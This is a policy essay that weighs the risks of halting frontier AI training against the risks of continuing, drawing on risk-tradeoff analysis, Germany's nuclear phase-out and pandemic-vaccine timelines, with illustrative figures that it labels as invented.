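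American environmental law has long had to deal with this ambiguity. Federal agencies compare their plans with "no action", and in 1981 guidance the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, gave that phrase two meanings. For a proposed project, such as a new dam, no action means not building it. For an ongoing programme, such as the management of a forest, it means continuing as before. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, because each training run looks like a new project and the industry as a whole looks like an ongoing programme. No action could therefore mean either not training a model or letting the industry continue.

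Take the solo halt, and suppose that the chances of a catastrophe, in 1,000, are as follows. All the figures are invented.

| | Caused by AI | Other causes, such as pandemics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains stronger models | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Everybody continues | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| American developers halt, rivals continue | 15 | 9 | 24 |

Compared with the frozen world in the first row, continuing adds 15 to the danger from AI. The danger also rises by 10 under the solo halt, but rivals cause that increase. A judge who holds American developers responsible only for their own models will not count it against the halt, and so will see continuing as the risky act.

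The second row uses current trends as the baseline, so continuing adds no danger. Halting removes 5 from the danger of AI and adds 1 to the danger from other causes, because it delays some defences. Halting is now the only act that adds a danger, so it fails the rule even though it lowers the total danger.

The third baseline is a world where rivals train stronger models and American developers do not. Compared with that world, continuing raises the danger from AI from 15 to 20. Continuing is still the risky act, but it adds only a third as much danger as it did to the frozen world. This assumes that rivals would not become much more reckless without American competition. If they did, and the danger without American development were 25 instead of 15, continuing would lower the danger by 5 and halting would be the risky act.

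In the original figures, the totals for continuing and halting differ by 4 in 1,000 whichever row serves as the baseline, because subtracting the same number from both doesn't change the difference. A decision-maker who compares the acts directly therefore doesn't need a baseline, but still has to forecast what each act would lead to, including how rivals would respond. Applying the rule means judging one act at a time by the danger it adds, which requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline changes which acts the rule condemns.

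The choice of baseline affects step 3 of the symmetry objection, the claim that halting carries an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe. A defender who replies that a halt merely leaves existing dangers in place is using a frozen world as the baseline, while a critic who counts delayed defences as a risk of halting is using current trends. Neither is mistaken about AI. But a frozen world is a poor forecast, because people will keep finding new uses for existing models, good and bad, even if nobody trains another. The US Office of Management and Budget's 2003 guidance on regulation, Circular A-4, recommended using as the baseline the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action, and trying more than one baseline where several are reasonable. For AI, this guidance favours a forecast of trends and rivals' behaviour over a frozen world. It doesn't settle the moral question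 of whether people bear more responsibility for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent.

Legal defaults can set a baseline without anyone defending it. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer, a policy analyst, argues that governments should treat innovations as innocent until proven guilty and that critics should have to prove an AI system dangerous by weighing costs and benefits. Thierer makes exceptions for harms that are, among other things, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. It is unclear whether these exceptions cover frontier AI. Its worst outcome would be catastrophic, but Thierer also rejects restrictions based on merely hypothetical dangers, and the dispute is partly about whether this danger is merely hypothetical.

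### Old plants and new plants

Regulators often favor the status quo by demanding more of new products than of old ones. *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983), by the lawyer Peter Huber, described this double standard in American law. An agency that wanted to restrict an old hazard usually had to show that it was dangerous, but the maker of a new drug or pesticide had to show that it was safe before selling it. Huber objected that new products often replace older, more dangerous ones. Strict rules for new products can therefore leave people exposed to the old ones for longer. New-source bias means judging new sources of risk more strictly than equally dangerous old ones.

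Economists have studied this kind of exemption most closely in air pollution. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission standards for new power plants and factories, while existing ones largely escaped them unless their owners made major modifications. Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz, in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), and Robert Stavins, in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), describe how this gave owners a reason to keep old plants running, since replacing or substantially rebuilding a plant ended its exemption. Stavins also gives reasons for treating new and old plants differently. Engineers can usually build pollution controls into a new plant more cheaply than they can add them to an old one, and changing the rules for people who have already invested can seem unfair. Existing firms also benefit from rules that burden their future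 competitors.

Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) studied 44 American electricity companies between 1969 and 1983 and estimated that the stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of the companies' generating equipment by about 3.3 years, or roughly a quarter. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that generating units that started up in or before 1978 produced 45 percent of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide. The GAO's figures do not isolate the effect of the law, because power plants last for decades under any rules.

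Other results are less clear. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone (2004) found that the rules in New York State discouraged owners from modifying their plants but had little effect on how many dirty plants closed. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that owners of exempt plants invested less in them when the government threatened to enforce the rules on modification more strictly, but did not detect an effect on emissions. There is good evidence that exempting old sources changes what owners do, but weaker evidence that it makes the air dirtier overall, partly because the same standards also made new plants cleaner.

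A halt to AI training would also ban stronger models while leaving existing ones in use, so people may depend for longer on models with known weaknesses that a successor might have fixed. Developers could still fix many of these weaknesses in existing models, if the halt allows it. But a new power plant makes the same electricity with less smoke, whereas a stronger AI model can do things that its predecessor could not, and some of those things are dangerous. New-source bias is a bias only if the old and new sources are equally dangerous, which supporters of a halt deny. The Clean Air Act example is therefore a reason to ask what people will use during a halt, but not a reason to assume that the newer model is safer.

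### Losses and the reversal test

The choice of baseline also affects how strongly people feel about an outcome, because they tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When it was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent did. The outcomes were identical, but the baseline was 600 deaths in the first description and none in the second.

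A halt can be reworded in the same way. Someone who starts from today's world will describe better vaccines from stronger AI as a gain that the halt postpones, while someone who expects those vaccines will describe the halt as taking them away. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. At that ratio, a delay that forgoes 100 units of benefit counts as 100 in the first description and 225 in the second, which could reverse a close decision. But David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence does not support a universal tendency toward loss aversion, so the multiplier is best treated as an illustration.

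*The Reversal Test* (2006), by Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, describes a way to detect a preference for the status quo. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction should consider changing it in the other direction. If that seems bad too, they need to explain why the present value is about the best one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they favour it merely because it is the present value. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to raising human intelligence, and it can also be applied to the pace of AI.

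Critics of a halt who think slower progress would be bad should ask whether progress at twice the present speed would be good. Some will say yes, which is consistent. Others would find it alarming, and they have to explain why the present speed is close to ideal. Investment, the supply of chips and competition between companies set that speed, and none of these gives any reason to expect it to be the safest.

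Supporters of a halt want slower progress and fear faster progress, so their view of the pace is consistent. But a halt also fixes capability at the level of the best existing models. If stronger models are too dangerous, would it also be better to withdraw the strongest existing ones? A supporter who rejects this has to explain why the best level happens to be the one developers had reached when the halt began.

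There may be good reasons to treat the present level of AI as special. Bostrom and Ord accept that a present level can be special because change is costly or risky in itself. Businesses and hospitals already depend on existing models, and withdrawing them would disrupt their work. Users have also learned something about how these models fail, which nobody can know about a model that does not exist. But the disruption argument also helps critics of a halt, since a sudden stop disrupts companies and investors too.

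Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test, which separates the cost of changing from the merits of the result. Suppose chips became so cheap that AI would progress twice as fast, and governments imposed controls that kept it at its present speed. Later, chips return to their old price. If the controls stay, progress will fall below its present speed, but lifting them would itself be a change. Someone who would have welcomed the controls but would now lift them needs a reason to prefer the present speed that does not rely on the cost of change. Someone who would leave them in place has accepted a slowdown. The test shifts the burden of explanation but does not prove which answer is correct. It also treats pace as a single quantity, although a person can consistently want faster work on vaccines and slower work on general models.

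### What the record of old hazards can show

Treating new risks more strictly than old ones is not always a bias, because an old hazard's record can put an upper limit on how dangerous it is likely to be. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated such a limit for human extinction from natural causes in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Natural extinction is a state risk, meaning one that accumulates over time, so if natural causes had a fixed probability p of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving T years would be about e^(−pT).

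If the annual probability of extinction, p, were large, humans would be very unlikely to have survived as long as they have. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 it is 10 percent. The researchers conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The same method applied to the genus *Homo*, which is about ten times older, gives a probable limit of 1 in 870,000.

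One objection is that humanity's survival may be weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several forms of this effect and found that it was unlikely to change the limits much. Their figures also agree with the typical lifespans of mammal species and the known frequency of large asteroid impacts and eruptions.

The limit weakens the objection that a halt would prolong humanity's exposure to natural extinction risks. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the two-year joint halt could add only about 1 in 43,500 to the risk of natural extinction, even if stronger AI would otherwise have removed all of that risk at once. The lowest figure in the range that Soares gave for AI, 2 percent, is about 870 times as large. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI. Applying the same calculation to the four years since ChatGPT appeared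 rules out only an extinction risk above 44 percent a year, and almost nobody believes the risk is that high.

But the calculation covers only natural extinction, and a halt also prolongs other dangers. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people without coming close to ending the species, so humanity's survival so far places no useful limit on the risk of pandemics that size. Air travel and dense cities have also changed how diseases spread, so the distant past is a less reliable guide even to natural outbreaks.

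The limit does not cover recent man-made hazards, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress. The same method applied to the 81 years since nuclear weapons appeared in 1945 supports a limit no tighter than about 3 percent a year. Laboratory-engineered pathogens have an even shorter record. Defences against such pathogens are among the main benefits that critics say a halt would delay, so the contrast between a well-known old danger and an unknown new one often fails where the symmetry objection relies on it most. The survival record justifies judging AI more strictly than asteroids, but it gives little support for judging AI more strictly than an engineered pandemic.

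## Listing the risks a halt creates and removes

After choosing a halt and a baseline, a decision-maker has to list the risks that the halt adds and those it removes. Regulators of food, drugs and air pollution have long faced the same task, and their work led to a method called risk-risk tradeoff analysis.

### Target risks and countervailing risks

The standard scheme comes from Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The target risk is the one that policymakers mainly want to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one that results from their attempt to reduce it. The scheme sorts countervailing risks by whether they are of the same type as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. The examples in the table come from Rascoff and Revesz's critique of the method, *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*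 (2002).

| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset: a ban on cyclamates, sweeteners suspected of causing cancer, led consumers to saccharin, which had caused cancer in rats | Risk substitution: less chlorine in drinking water means fewer cancers but more microbial disease |
| Different people | Risk transfer: recycling lead batteries keeps lead out of the environment but exposes smelter workers and their neighbours to it | Risk transformation: strict fuel-economy rules cut pollution but push some drivers into smaller, less safe cars |

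The target risk of an AI halt here is loss of control over a model stronger than today's best. The main danger of a solo halt is that a less careful developer abroad trains such a model instead. This is an offset, because a global catastrophe would fall on the same people wherever it began. It would be a transfer if the harm were local, such as an accident that disabled hospitals in that developer's own country. Delayed pandemic defences and prolonged stagnation are substitutions as long as everyone shares the harm. But delay is closer to a transformation for a patient who dies in 2028 for lack of a drug that stronger AI would have helped find, because that patient gains little from protection against a disaster in 2040.

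The type of tradeoff determines what the decision-maker has to compare. For an offset, they only need to ask whether the halt raises or lowers the total chance of an AI catastrophe. A substitution involves unlike harms, such as deaths from disease and the loss of political freedom, and no single probability covers both. When the danger moves to other people, the decision-maker must also consider whether that is fair, especially if those people had no say.

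Graham and Wiener compare risks by six factors: how probable the harm is, how many people are exposed, how severe it is, how certain the estimates are, when the harm would happen and how it is distributed. The rule considers only severity and certainty.

Some countervailing risks turn out to be minor. Whipple accepted in *Redistributing Risk* (1985), an early essay on the subject, that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk elsewhere. For example, ground-level ozone damages the lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet light, and in 1999 a US appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to consider whether a stricter ozone limit would lead to more skin cancer and cataracts. Rascoff and Revesz report that the agency studied the effect and judged it negligible compared with the benefits.

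### Germany's nuclear phase-out

In other cases the countervailing risk may be larger. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. The target risks were a reactor accident and nuclear waste. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what the closures cost.

Researchers could not observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors running, so they had to estimate it. As Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*, they trained a machine-learning model on data from German power plants from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and the limits of the grid. They then compared a scenario with the reactors closed to one with them still running, and treated the difference as the effect of closing them.

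Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost power. Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. In *The Unintended Consequences*, Winters gives annual averages from an earlier version of the study: about 8,550 deaths from power-plant pollution with the phase-out and 7,407 without it. Burning more hard coal accounts for roughly 900 of the approximately 1,140 additional deaths a year.

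These figures depend heavily on what replaced the reactors. In Winters's table, renewable output is the same in both scenarios. If the closures led Germany to build wind and solar power sooner, some of the lost power was replaced cleanly and the estimate is too high. Deschenes reports that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables. WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimates about 24,000 premature deaths since the phase-out began. It assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all of the lost power and that coal made up 98 percent of the replacement until 2023, compared with about 65 percent in Winters's table. The two totals cover different periods and different numbers of reactors, so they can't be compared directly.

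Another objection is that the study's question is too narrow. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, an outside researcher named Delucchi argued that the more important question is how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term, as it gives up fossil fuels entirely. A policy that causes deaths for ten years could still be part of a good fifty-year plan, but someone would have to show that it is.

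The benefits of the phase-out are also hard to quantify, as Deschenes concedes. Even so, Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the benefits to exceed the costs. They could reach that conclusion because reactors have a long operating record and the effects of coal smoke are well studied. A halt to AI has no comparable record or research to draw on, and nobody has measured how far existing models, narrow AI or foreign models would substitute for the systems it would prevent.

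The phase-out remained popular, with 81 percent support in a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites. One likely reason is that nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) compares road accidents, which kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, with train and plane crashes, which kill far fewer but cause more emotion. If a halt delayed a medicine, the deaths that medicine would have prevented would be at least as hard to trace, so the public could easily overlook them.

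### Fourteen ways a pause could backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways in which an AI pause, or the effort to bring one about, could do harm beyond postponing the benefits. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and short delays are usually optimal in his numerical models, but the list can be judged separately from the models.

Three of the fourteen risks involve work that moves instead of stopping. Developers may go underground or shift to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security may move AI from civilian to military projects, with less oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat, or accuse one another of cheating until a conflict breaks out. Supporters of a halt reply that these are risks of a failed halt, and that even a failed halt may be safer than racing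 ahead. The second point is fair, since a failed halt may still stop most of the work. But governments can't guarantee that a halt will succeed, so the list should include the ways it could fail.

A pause could also cause a recession and a gloomier public mood, in which people fight harder over limited resources. It would leave the world exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that stronger AI might have reduced. Supporters of a pause answer that the economy prospered before advanced AI, and that stronger AI may well add more danger than it removes. The first answer is weak, because an economy can be hurt by losing investment it has come to depend on. The second is the main point in dispute, and settling it requires comparing the danger stronger AI would add with the danger it would remove.

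AI capabilities could also jump after a halt if chip production continued during it. Better algorithms would make the jump larger, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. In an extreme case, the halt would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, beyond any government's control. Enforcing a long halt might also require an apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism, and a brief moratorium might turn into a permanent ban.

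Supporters have replies to all three. They point out that governments control nuclear materials and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and argue that large data centres are no harder to control. They also say that a proper halt would stop progress in chips and algorithms too, and would end only when there was a consensus on safety. But avoiding the jump this way makes the other two dangers worse. Stopping work on algorithms means monitoring researchers and their computers, which is far more intrusive than inspecting data centres, and waiting for a consensus makes a permanent ban more likely.

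A pause might also come too early, leading people to conclude it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Supporters think this might have happened with a pause in 2023 but is unlikely now.

The remaining five come from campaigning for a pause:

- The campaign may produce badly designed rules that add paperwork without reducing the risk.
- It may draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify their competition.
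- It may radicalise some people and polarise the debate.
- It may provoke AI companies into closing ranks against safety researchers.
- Governments may ignore the warnings, and if no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose credibility.

An organisation deciding whether to campaign for a halt should take these risks seriously. A government already considering a proposed halt will face most of them whatever it decides, and the last cannot happen if the halt goes ahead. Most of them are therefore irrelevant to the comparison between halting and continuing.

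Bostrom also explains how the dangers depend on who stops. A leading company that uses up its lead on extra precautions avoids many of them, because its pause needs no enforcement and ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium, such as the solo halt, is more likely to lead to bureaucracy and militarisation, and can last too long. An international prohibition with effective verification may prevent militarisation, but is more likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere else. The joint halt is closer to a more limited arrangement that Bostrom thinks might be possible. The United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

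### What a halt may also reduce

The only two good side effects Bostrom mentions come from calls for a pause, which could bring more money for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing, and more serious preparation for advanced AI. Rascoff and Revesz argue that this kind of imbalance is a general fault of the method, because analysts who search only for countervailing risks will find nothing else. Regulation often has side benefits too. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide.

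They trace the bias to the method's history. It gained influence in the United States after the elections of 1980 and 1994, when opponents of regulation gained power. Environmental groups distrusted it too. According to Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency removed risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of those groups' leaders.

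Graham and Wiener considered side benefits but expected them to be rarer than side harms. They argued that organised groups persuade officials to shift risks onto people who are absent from the discussion, while no comparable force produces unexpected benefits. Rascoff and Revesz reply that this can explain only harms that move to other people, and that groups on several sides usually contest a regulation. A group that wants a rule also has a reason to prefer one with side benefits, because the people who gain are potential allies. This answers the claim that side benefits are generally rare, but it doesn't show that they are large in any particular case. People with no voice could also lose whether AI development halts or continues. Patients in poor countries would have little say in an agreement between the United States and China to halt it, and they have just as little say in what AI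 companies train.

A halt could reduce at least four dangers besides loss of control. One is misuse, because criminals and terrorists could not obtain models that nobody has trained, though they could still use existing ones. Bostrom warns that as AI approaches human-level generality, it could spread the ability to make biological weapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist, but a halt before that point would postpone these dangers.

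A halt could also make economic disruption less sudden, giving workers and schools more time to adjust to existing models. But a jump in capabilities after the halt could make the disruption more abrupt. A halt might also limit the concentration of power, since other developers could catch up with the best existing models while the leaders were paused. In the solo halt, some of the power that American companies lose would go to their rivals abroad. Finally, a halt could slow a race between states if each government could verify that the other had stopped. The solo halt offers no such assurance, and a rival government might respond by easing off or by hurrying to take the lead.

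Side benefits do not save a halt under the rule. They count only if the decision-maker compares the two options as wholes.

### Mistakes in drawing up the list

A list can leave out the risks of halting or the risks of continuing, or it can include both but treat them unequally. A report from the National Academies warns that when analysts are more cautious about some risks than others, regulators may replace a small risk with a large one. Someone who compares the worst case for loss of control with the most likely case for delayed vaccines makes this mistake, as does someone who does the reverse.

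Another mistake is to count one risk several times. Suppose a halt adds 3 percentage points to the chance that a foreign developer causes a catastrophe. A critic who lists this as "work moves abroad", "America loses its lead" and "less careful developers take over" may seem to have found 9 points of added risk. Supporters of a halt can make the same mistake. If they define the risk a halt removes as any catastrophe from stronger AI, that already includes a pandemic engineered with its help, so they can't also list reduced misuse as a separate benefit. A useful check is whether one entry could happen without the other.

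The third mistake is to list a harm without a mechanism, as when someone writes only that a halt will make society less hopeful. Each entry should explain what the halt causes people to do and why that makes the harm more likely. A chain of causes is still weak if nobody has evidence for its links. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a worker-safety rule, arguing that its cost would reduce employment and incomes and that poorer workers are less healthy. According to Rascoff and Revesz, congressional investigators found that the office had applied the method incorrectly, and the office let the rule go forward. Bostrom's path from a pause to recession, pessimism and conflict has even more links.

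### Both sides for the two halts

The table compares each halt with a forecast in which American and Chinese developers keep training stronger models.

| Risk and mechanism | Joint halt | Solo halt |
|---|---|---|
| **May increase** | | |
| Pandemics and other existing dangers, because better defences arrive later | Delay of up to two years | Delay of up to one year, shorter if foreign models help |
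| Loss of control abroad, because less careful developers take the lead | Third countries and hidden projects | All foreign developers, including China's |
| A sudden jump in capability, because chips and algorithms improve during the halt | Two years of progress released at once | One year of progress, for American developers only |
| Economic stagnation, because investment and productivity growth fall | Both countries, with effects elsewhere | Mainly the United States |
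| Militarisation, because secret military work is exempt | Lower if inspectors can check military sites | Higher, because nobody outside checks |
| Lasting restrictions, because the halt or its enforcement outlives its purpose | Higher, because verification needs a permanent staff and few rivals press for an end | Lower, because rivals' progress creates pressure to resume |
| **May reduce** | | |
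| Loss of control over a stronger model, because participants do not train one | In both leading countries | In the United States only |
| Misuse of stronger models, because fewer exist | Reduced widely, apart from models trained outside the agreement | Reduced less, because foreign models remain available |
| Sudden economic disruption, because people have time to adapt | Two years to adapt | One year, with competition from foreign AI |
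| Concentration of power, because other developers catch up | Leaders in both countries lose ground to others | American companies lose ground, and foreign ones may gain power |
| Racing between states, because each can see that the other has stopped | Reduced while verification works | Little or no reduction, and possibly an increase |

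## Estimating the protection that a halt would delay

A halt may increase risk chiefly by delaying better defences against existing dangers. Pandemics are the main example, and researchers have published enough figures about them to attempt a rough estimate.

### The calculation

The risk that a halt adds by delaying a protection is roughly

added risk ≈ p × s × d,

where p is the yearly probability of the catastrophe, s is the share of that probability that stronger AI would remove, and d is the number of years by which the halt delays the protection. People keep using existing models during a halt, so s covers only what stronger models would add.

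The formula follows from the first section's treatment of state risk. With a constant hazard p, the chance of catastrophe over d years is 1 − e^(−pd) without the protection and 1 − e^(−p(1−s)d) with it. When p is small, these are approximately pd and p(1−s)d, which differ by psd.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, at 1 in 30 over the following century. At a constant yearly rate, that is about 0.034 percent a year. If, for illustration, stronger AI would remove half of this danger and the joint halt delays that benefit by the full two years, the halt adds 0.034 × 0.5 × 2, or about 0.034 percentage points of risk (roughly 1 in 3,000). The solo halt, with its one-year delay, adds half as much. The joint halt's added risk is about fifteen times the highest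 plausible risk of extinction from natural causes over two years.

The delay in the formula need not equal the length of the halt. If developers catch up quickly afterwards, the protection may arrive only a year late. In many cases, the extra exposure also comes after the halt. If stronger AI would have produced a defence in 2032 and the joint halt postpones it to 2034, the extra exposure falls in 2032 and 2033, and p should be the probability for those years. Dividing the century's risk evenly among its years probably overstates the danger now and understates it later, because more people are gaining the skills needed to engineer a pathogen.

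*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies similar reasoning to every existential risk at once. It estimates that each extra year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about 1 percentage point, so delay reduces total risk as long as a year without superintelligence adds less than that from other sources. On Ord's figures, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together add far less. The 1-point estimate is a very uncertain guess, because it assumes that the risk stood at 50 percent in 2022 and would take about fifty years of research to remove. The essay also classes synthetic biology as a step risk, which comes with the arrival of a technology instead of building up each year. If that is right, a yearly figure for the risk is only an average. A two-year delay would matter a great deal if the dangerous technology arrived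 during those two years without protection, and hardly at all otherwise.

### Estimates of the yearly probability

Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the result for the joint halt could be anywhere from about 0.011 to 0.105 percentage points. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly narrow and suggests that uncertainty of orders of magnitude may be appropriate. *Exaggerating the risks* argues that Ord gives too little support for his estimate of 1 in 30, and notes that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie produced many estimates orders of magnitude lower. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe over the next hundred years could be as high as 1 in 100, which is under a third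 of Ord's figure.

Recent surveys ask about a smaller and nearer event. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people a similar question that counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 percent and a quarter at or above 1 percent.

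The table applies the formula to these estimates and keeps the illustrative share of one half. Multiplying that share by a delay of two years gives 1, so the joint halt's added risk equals the yearly probability.

| Estimate | Event | Joint halt adds (percentage points) | Solo halt adds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | 0.034 | 0.017 |
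| 80,000 Hours, upper figure | Extinction from a biological catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Parry and colleagues, lower quartile | The same, or $1 trillion in damage | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Parry and colleagues, upper quartile | The same, or $1 trillion in damage | 1 | 0.5 |

The larger estimates are mostly for less severe events, so it would be a mistake to add the rows together or pick the largest. Someone who wants only to prevent extinction needs the first two rows, and someone who also wants to prevent mass death needs the others. The two quartiles differ by a factor of 200, which partly supports the critics' claim that nobody can quantify this risk of halting. But the answers moved closer together when Parry and colleagues showed respondents a relevant experiment and one another's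 forecasts, then repeated the survey.

### From the first case to the last dose

The share that stronger AI would remove is harder to defend than the yearly probability, and the figure of one half is invented. One way to judge the share is to look at the response to a real epidemic and ask which stages better AI could shorten. The best recent case is the epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, reports that the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by 30 November 2026.

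Data tools have already helped with detection, the first stage of outbreak response. Etien Luc Koua of the World Health Organization's Africa office credits epidemic intelligence with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two (ICT&health, *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks*, 2026). But software that scans health reports cannot flag patients whom no clinic has reported, and the Bundibugyo outbreak was still detected late. It came to light on 15 May, with signs that it had already been spreading for several weeks. *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cases were then doubling about every ten days. At that rate, cases roughly quadruple during three weeks of undetected spread.

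Next, laboratories have to identify the pathogen. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord singles out metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. He thinks it would have shown Chinese doctors in 2019 that they were facing a new relative of SARS. The main obstacle is getting sequencing machines into hospitals, and stronger AI models would do little to speed that up. Researchers were still publishing work on faster tests for Bundibugyo in September 2026, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *Faster diagnostics, deeper insights*.

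AI has achieved most in design. When Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted some 200 million. Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (June 2026) reported that a University of Cambridge vaccine was the first designed entirely by AI to be tested in people. Its developers intend it to work against a wide range of viruses, including those behind SARS, MERS and Covid-19, according to South China Morning Post's *First AI-designed 'universal vaccine' tested in humans* (2026). But design did not delay the Bundibugyo response. CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, according to Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (2026). The first vaccine designed specifically for Bundibugyo to reach efficacy testing reuses the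 technology of the Oxford/AstraZeneca Covid vaccine.

Trials took much longer. Researchers gave the first volunteers an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. In mid-October, the large trial of whether vaccines prevent the disease was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). It began later that month with a vaccine made for the related virus. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo itself joined on 30 November, more than six months after the outbreak came to light. Confirmed cases had stood at about 7,200 in mid-September, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), and nearly 5,000 more people fell ill in the eleven weeks before that vaccine joined. The trial vaccinates the contacts of confirmed patients,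 and researchers must then wait out the incubation period to see who becomes infected. Better forecasts, which CEPI is funding, can't shorten that wait, but they can help researchers decide where to recruit.

Manufacture can overlap with trials if someone is willing to pay for doses that may prove useless. The Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked. That is a large stock for a regional outbreak, but a single dose for everyone in the world would take about 13,000 times as many, and factories and raw materials would then limit production. Doses must also be distributed, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) found that outbreaks in 2025 exposed persistent weaknesses in detection, coordination and access. The secretariat monitors the 100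 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat. In its January report, it judged that the target was not yet achievable in many areas, according to ANRS's *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission* (2026).

Suppose a vaccine response takes 300 days, with 30 for detection and identification, 20 for design, 130 for trials, and 120 for manufacture and distribution. If stronger AI halved the time for everything before the trials, the vaccine would arrive 25 days sooner, a saving of about 8 percent. Faster detection would help more than this figure reflects, because isolation and contact tracing would also start earlier. Even so, speeding up the early stages could shorten the response only slightly, because the later stages take 250 of the 300 days.

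The best argument for a larger share is that AI could help people prepare before an outbreak. A vaccine that covers a whole family of viruses could go through safety trials between outbreaks, so part of the slowest stage would be done before an emergency. A halt could delay the design of such vaccines, though it would not stop work on candidates already in trials. Ord is also optimistic about cleaner indoor air and germ-killing ultraviolet light, which work against unknown pathogens and depend more on building work than on computing. A share of one half therefore looks too high for a two-year delay. One tenth is easier to defend, though still a guess, and with Ord's probability it gives the joint halt an added risk of about 0.007 percentage points. The figure would be lower still if narrow AI could supply some of the protection.

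### Help for attackers

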